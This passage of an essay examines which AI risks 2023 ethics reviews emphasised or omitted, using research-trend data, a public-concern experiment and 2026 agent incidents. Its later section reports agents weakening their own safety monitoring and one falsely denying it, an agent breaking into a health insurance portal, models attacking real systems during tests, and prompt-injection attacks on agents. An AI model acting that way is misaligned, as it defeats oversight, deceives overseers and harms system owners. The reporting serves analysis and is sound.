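Hagendorff ranks some of these subjects separately, with safety second, alignment ninth and job losses twelfth. Loss of control therefore gets more attention than labor in this sample. Concentration of power falls under fairness and has no topic of its own. Hagendorff considers many scenarios about advanced AI speculative and warns against letting them distort the assessment of present risks.

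A list can also name a harm to a community even if nobody from that community helped write it, and the percentages don't measure this. The sample by Jobin and colleagues included no guidelines from individual African or South American countries, which gives some support to the complaint about who writes the lists.

Both complaints apply much better to reviews in medicine and education. Jobs, corporate power and loss of control are missing from Lo's five issues and from the most common concerns in Sallam's review. Few of the healthcare reviews that Yarar and colleagues collected mentioned financial costs or environmental impact. The education literature covers inequality somewhat better, since unequal access was a common concern in its most cited papers.

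These omissions are unsurprising, because a physician deciding whether to let a chatbot summarize patients' records needs to know whether the summaries are accurate and the records stay private. The concentration of power in a few laboratories may matter more to society, but it hardly affects that decision. The Repository's percentages don't cover these reviews, so someone who reads mainly medical journals and someone who reads general lists could reasonably disagree about which risks "the standard list" neglects.

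### Absence and crowding out

An author may omit a risk because it is outside the subject, because it seems unlikely, or because the technology that creates it doesn't exist yet. A risk is crowded out only if the author would have included it, or a foundation would have paid for research on it, had another risk not taken its place.

Some concerns can crowd out others only where space, money or time is limited. Adding a line to a risk list takes almost no effort, but research budgets, conference programs and legislators' schedules are harder to expand. If the reviews of 2023 did crowd out other concerns, the effect should be larger in grants and laws than in the lists.

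To measure it, researchers would need a counterfactual, an estimate of how much attention each risk would have received without the reviews. Comparing the years before and after 2023 isn't enough, because ChatGPT arrived at nearly the same time as the reviews and changed what people worried about. A better design would compare two similar fields, only one of which had a widely read early review:

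effect of the review = change in attention in the field with the review − change in the field without it

Suppose the share of papers mentioning job losses fell from 12% to 8% in a field with an ethics review and from 10% to 7% in a field without one. The changes are −4 and −3 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the review is −1 point, and three-quarters of the fall in the first field would have happened anyway. This conclusion assumes that the two fields would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is difficult to check. A suitable field without a review would also be difficult to find, since so many disciplines had one by the end of 2023.

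The Repository would allow a cruder test. If covering one risk leaves less room for others, lists that include privacy should be less likely to include loss of control than other lists of the same length. Finding no such difference would count against crowding out within lists, but finding one could just mean that different authors have different interests. No one seems to have published either test.

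### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi did test one kind of crowding out among members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

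Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

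| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

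If existential headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. The experiments therefore provide no consistent evidence of a distraction effect, though they don't rule out a small one. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

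In the first row, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to support the view in its title. It accepts that distraction sometimes happens, but says that people should usually assume claims of distraction are false.

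The experiments can't rule out a distraction effect among researchers or governments. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every risk as serious, but a reviewer with a word limit or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, saying that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

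The experiments also tested whether stories about existential risk reduce concern about harms such as bias. The 2023 reviews could have caused the gaps in the list only if the effect ran mostly in the opposite direction, with attention to bias and privacy reducing attention to other risks.

### Changes in research on language models

If the early reviews had set researchers' priorities, bias and privacy should have kept or increased their share of later work. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides data on this from almost 250,000 computer science papers dated January 2022 to March 2025, most from arXiv and the rest from leading conferences and a journal. The researchers used a language model to read the abstracts and select 14,648 papers that discussed the limitations of language models in some depth, then used software to sort these papers by topic.

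On arXiv, the share of limitation papers on bias and fairness fell from a peak near 25% to about 13%. Alignment rose to about 18% by 2025. Problems with multimodal models, one of the gaps Hagendorff had named, rose from about 2% to nearly 10%, so researchers were already filling that gap. Security rose slightly, and privacy changed little. A paper could belong to several topics, so one topic's share could grow without reducing another's.

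These figures make the fall in the share of papers on bias look more certain than it is. Kostikova and colleagues sorted the papers with a second method, which put each paper in only one topic, and found no clear trend for bias. In the papers from conferences and the journal, the share on bias fell from about 17% in spring 2023 to 10% at the end of 2024, but the change was not statistically significant.

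Research on a topic can grow even as its share of the field falls. By the researchers' figures, work on limitations grew 28-fold on arXiv during the period. If bias's share of that work fell from 25% to 13%, research on bias still grew about 15-fold (28 × 13/25). So it would be wrong to say that alignment crowded out research on bias, or that bias crowded out AI welfare because few lists mention AI welfare.

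The topics' shares varied a good deal until about the second quarter of 2023, when many of the fast reviews appeared, and then became steadier or began to change more gradually. This timing may not mean that the reviews had an effect, because most topics had fewer than 100 papers on arXiv before then, and shares calculated from small numbers jump around. Kostikova and colleagues connect the change to the growth in papers and the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other large models.

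### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began reporting harm from misbehaving agents, which the best-known reviews of 2023 had barely considered. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 such cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one case, an agent broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two more cases, reported in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

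*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

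The table compares these incidents with the main concerns in the reviews by Sallam, Lo, Dwivedi and colleagues, Nah and colleagues, and Stahl and Eke. The matches are approximate.

| Incident | Closest main concern in the five reviews | Closest category in the Repository |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a health insurance portal | Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI with dangerous capabilities |
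| Agents weaken the monitoring of their own behavior | None | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones |
| Models attack real systems during a test | Security | AI with dangerous capabilities |

Even the matches with privacy and security are loose. Reviewers in 2023 worried mainly that a chatbot would reveal personal data or that a criminal would use one to write malicious code. Their main concerns did not include a system breaking into a computer when nobody had asked it to attack a real target.

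The omission is a weak criticism of the reviews, because most of the reviewers had set out to describe the effects of the first version of ChatGPT, which could only write replies. General lists of AI risks did better, and ten from 2023 included AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. That category isn't a perfect match, because Anthropic attributed its incidents to recklessness in carrying out a task, and OpenAI said the weakened monitoring might have come from harmless over-persistence. The multi-agent category would not cover most of these cases, which did not come from several systems interacting.

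Authors were slow to change the standard list even when they wrote about agents. In March 2025, Luo, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *Large Language Model Agent*. Their discussion of ethical concerns begins with bias, misinformation and privacy, and continues with accountability, copyright and carbon emissions. Almost all of it also applies to chatbots.

But the sources for that discussion don't suggest that the 2023 reviews were responsible. Luo and colleagues cite the "stochastic parrots" paper for accountability, and they cite the 2021 report on foundation models and DeepMind's 2021 list for privacy. All three are older than ChatGPT, so this discussion also seems to be inherited from earlier work.

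Luo and colleagues also discuss newer dangers at length, but under security rather than ethics. They describe attacks in which a hidden instruction on a web page takes control of an agent, and attacks in which one corrupted agent passes malicious instructions to the rest. The ethics section alone therefore gives the false impression that the survey leaves out the risks peculiar to agents. But most of these attacks begin with a hostile person, and Luo and colleagues say much less about agents that cause harm while doing ordinary tasks.

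Newer risk lists cover more of what the standard list left out. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine additions, including lists about robots, AI systems that conduct scientific experiments, and sudden or gradual loss of control. For two of the nine, researchers started from reported incidents, 499 in one case and 135 in the other. This method makes it easier to notice harms that earlier authors missed, though it can't be used to identify harms that haven't happened yet.

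### A rule against cruelty to AI models

A stronger version of the claim about the 2023 reviews is that leaving a concern off the standard list makes it unlikely to influence policy. AI welfare is a good test of this claim because it is the rarest category in the Repository.

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its AI models. The company said it would apply the ban only in extreme cases, when a user is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction and model testing. It took effect on November 12 as part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026).

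Sood (2026) explains in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule is enforced mainly by Claude ending the conversation. Sood adds that the rule does not explicitly mention banning users. The policy as a whole does allow Anthropic to suspend or close the account of someone who breaks it.

A concern found in two of 74 documents therefore became a rule at one of the leading AI companies. Whether or not AI models can suffer, this shows that a risk can influence company policy without being on the standard list. But the rule affects few users and probably costs Anthropic little. It would be much harder to persuade a legislature to act on a neglected risk, or a foundation to fund years of research on it, and being on the standard list might still help with that.
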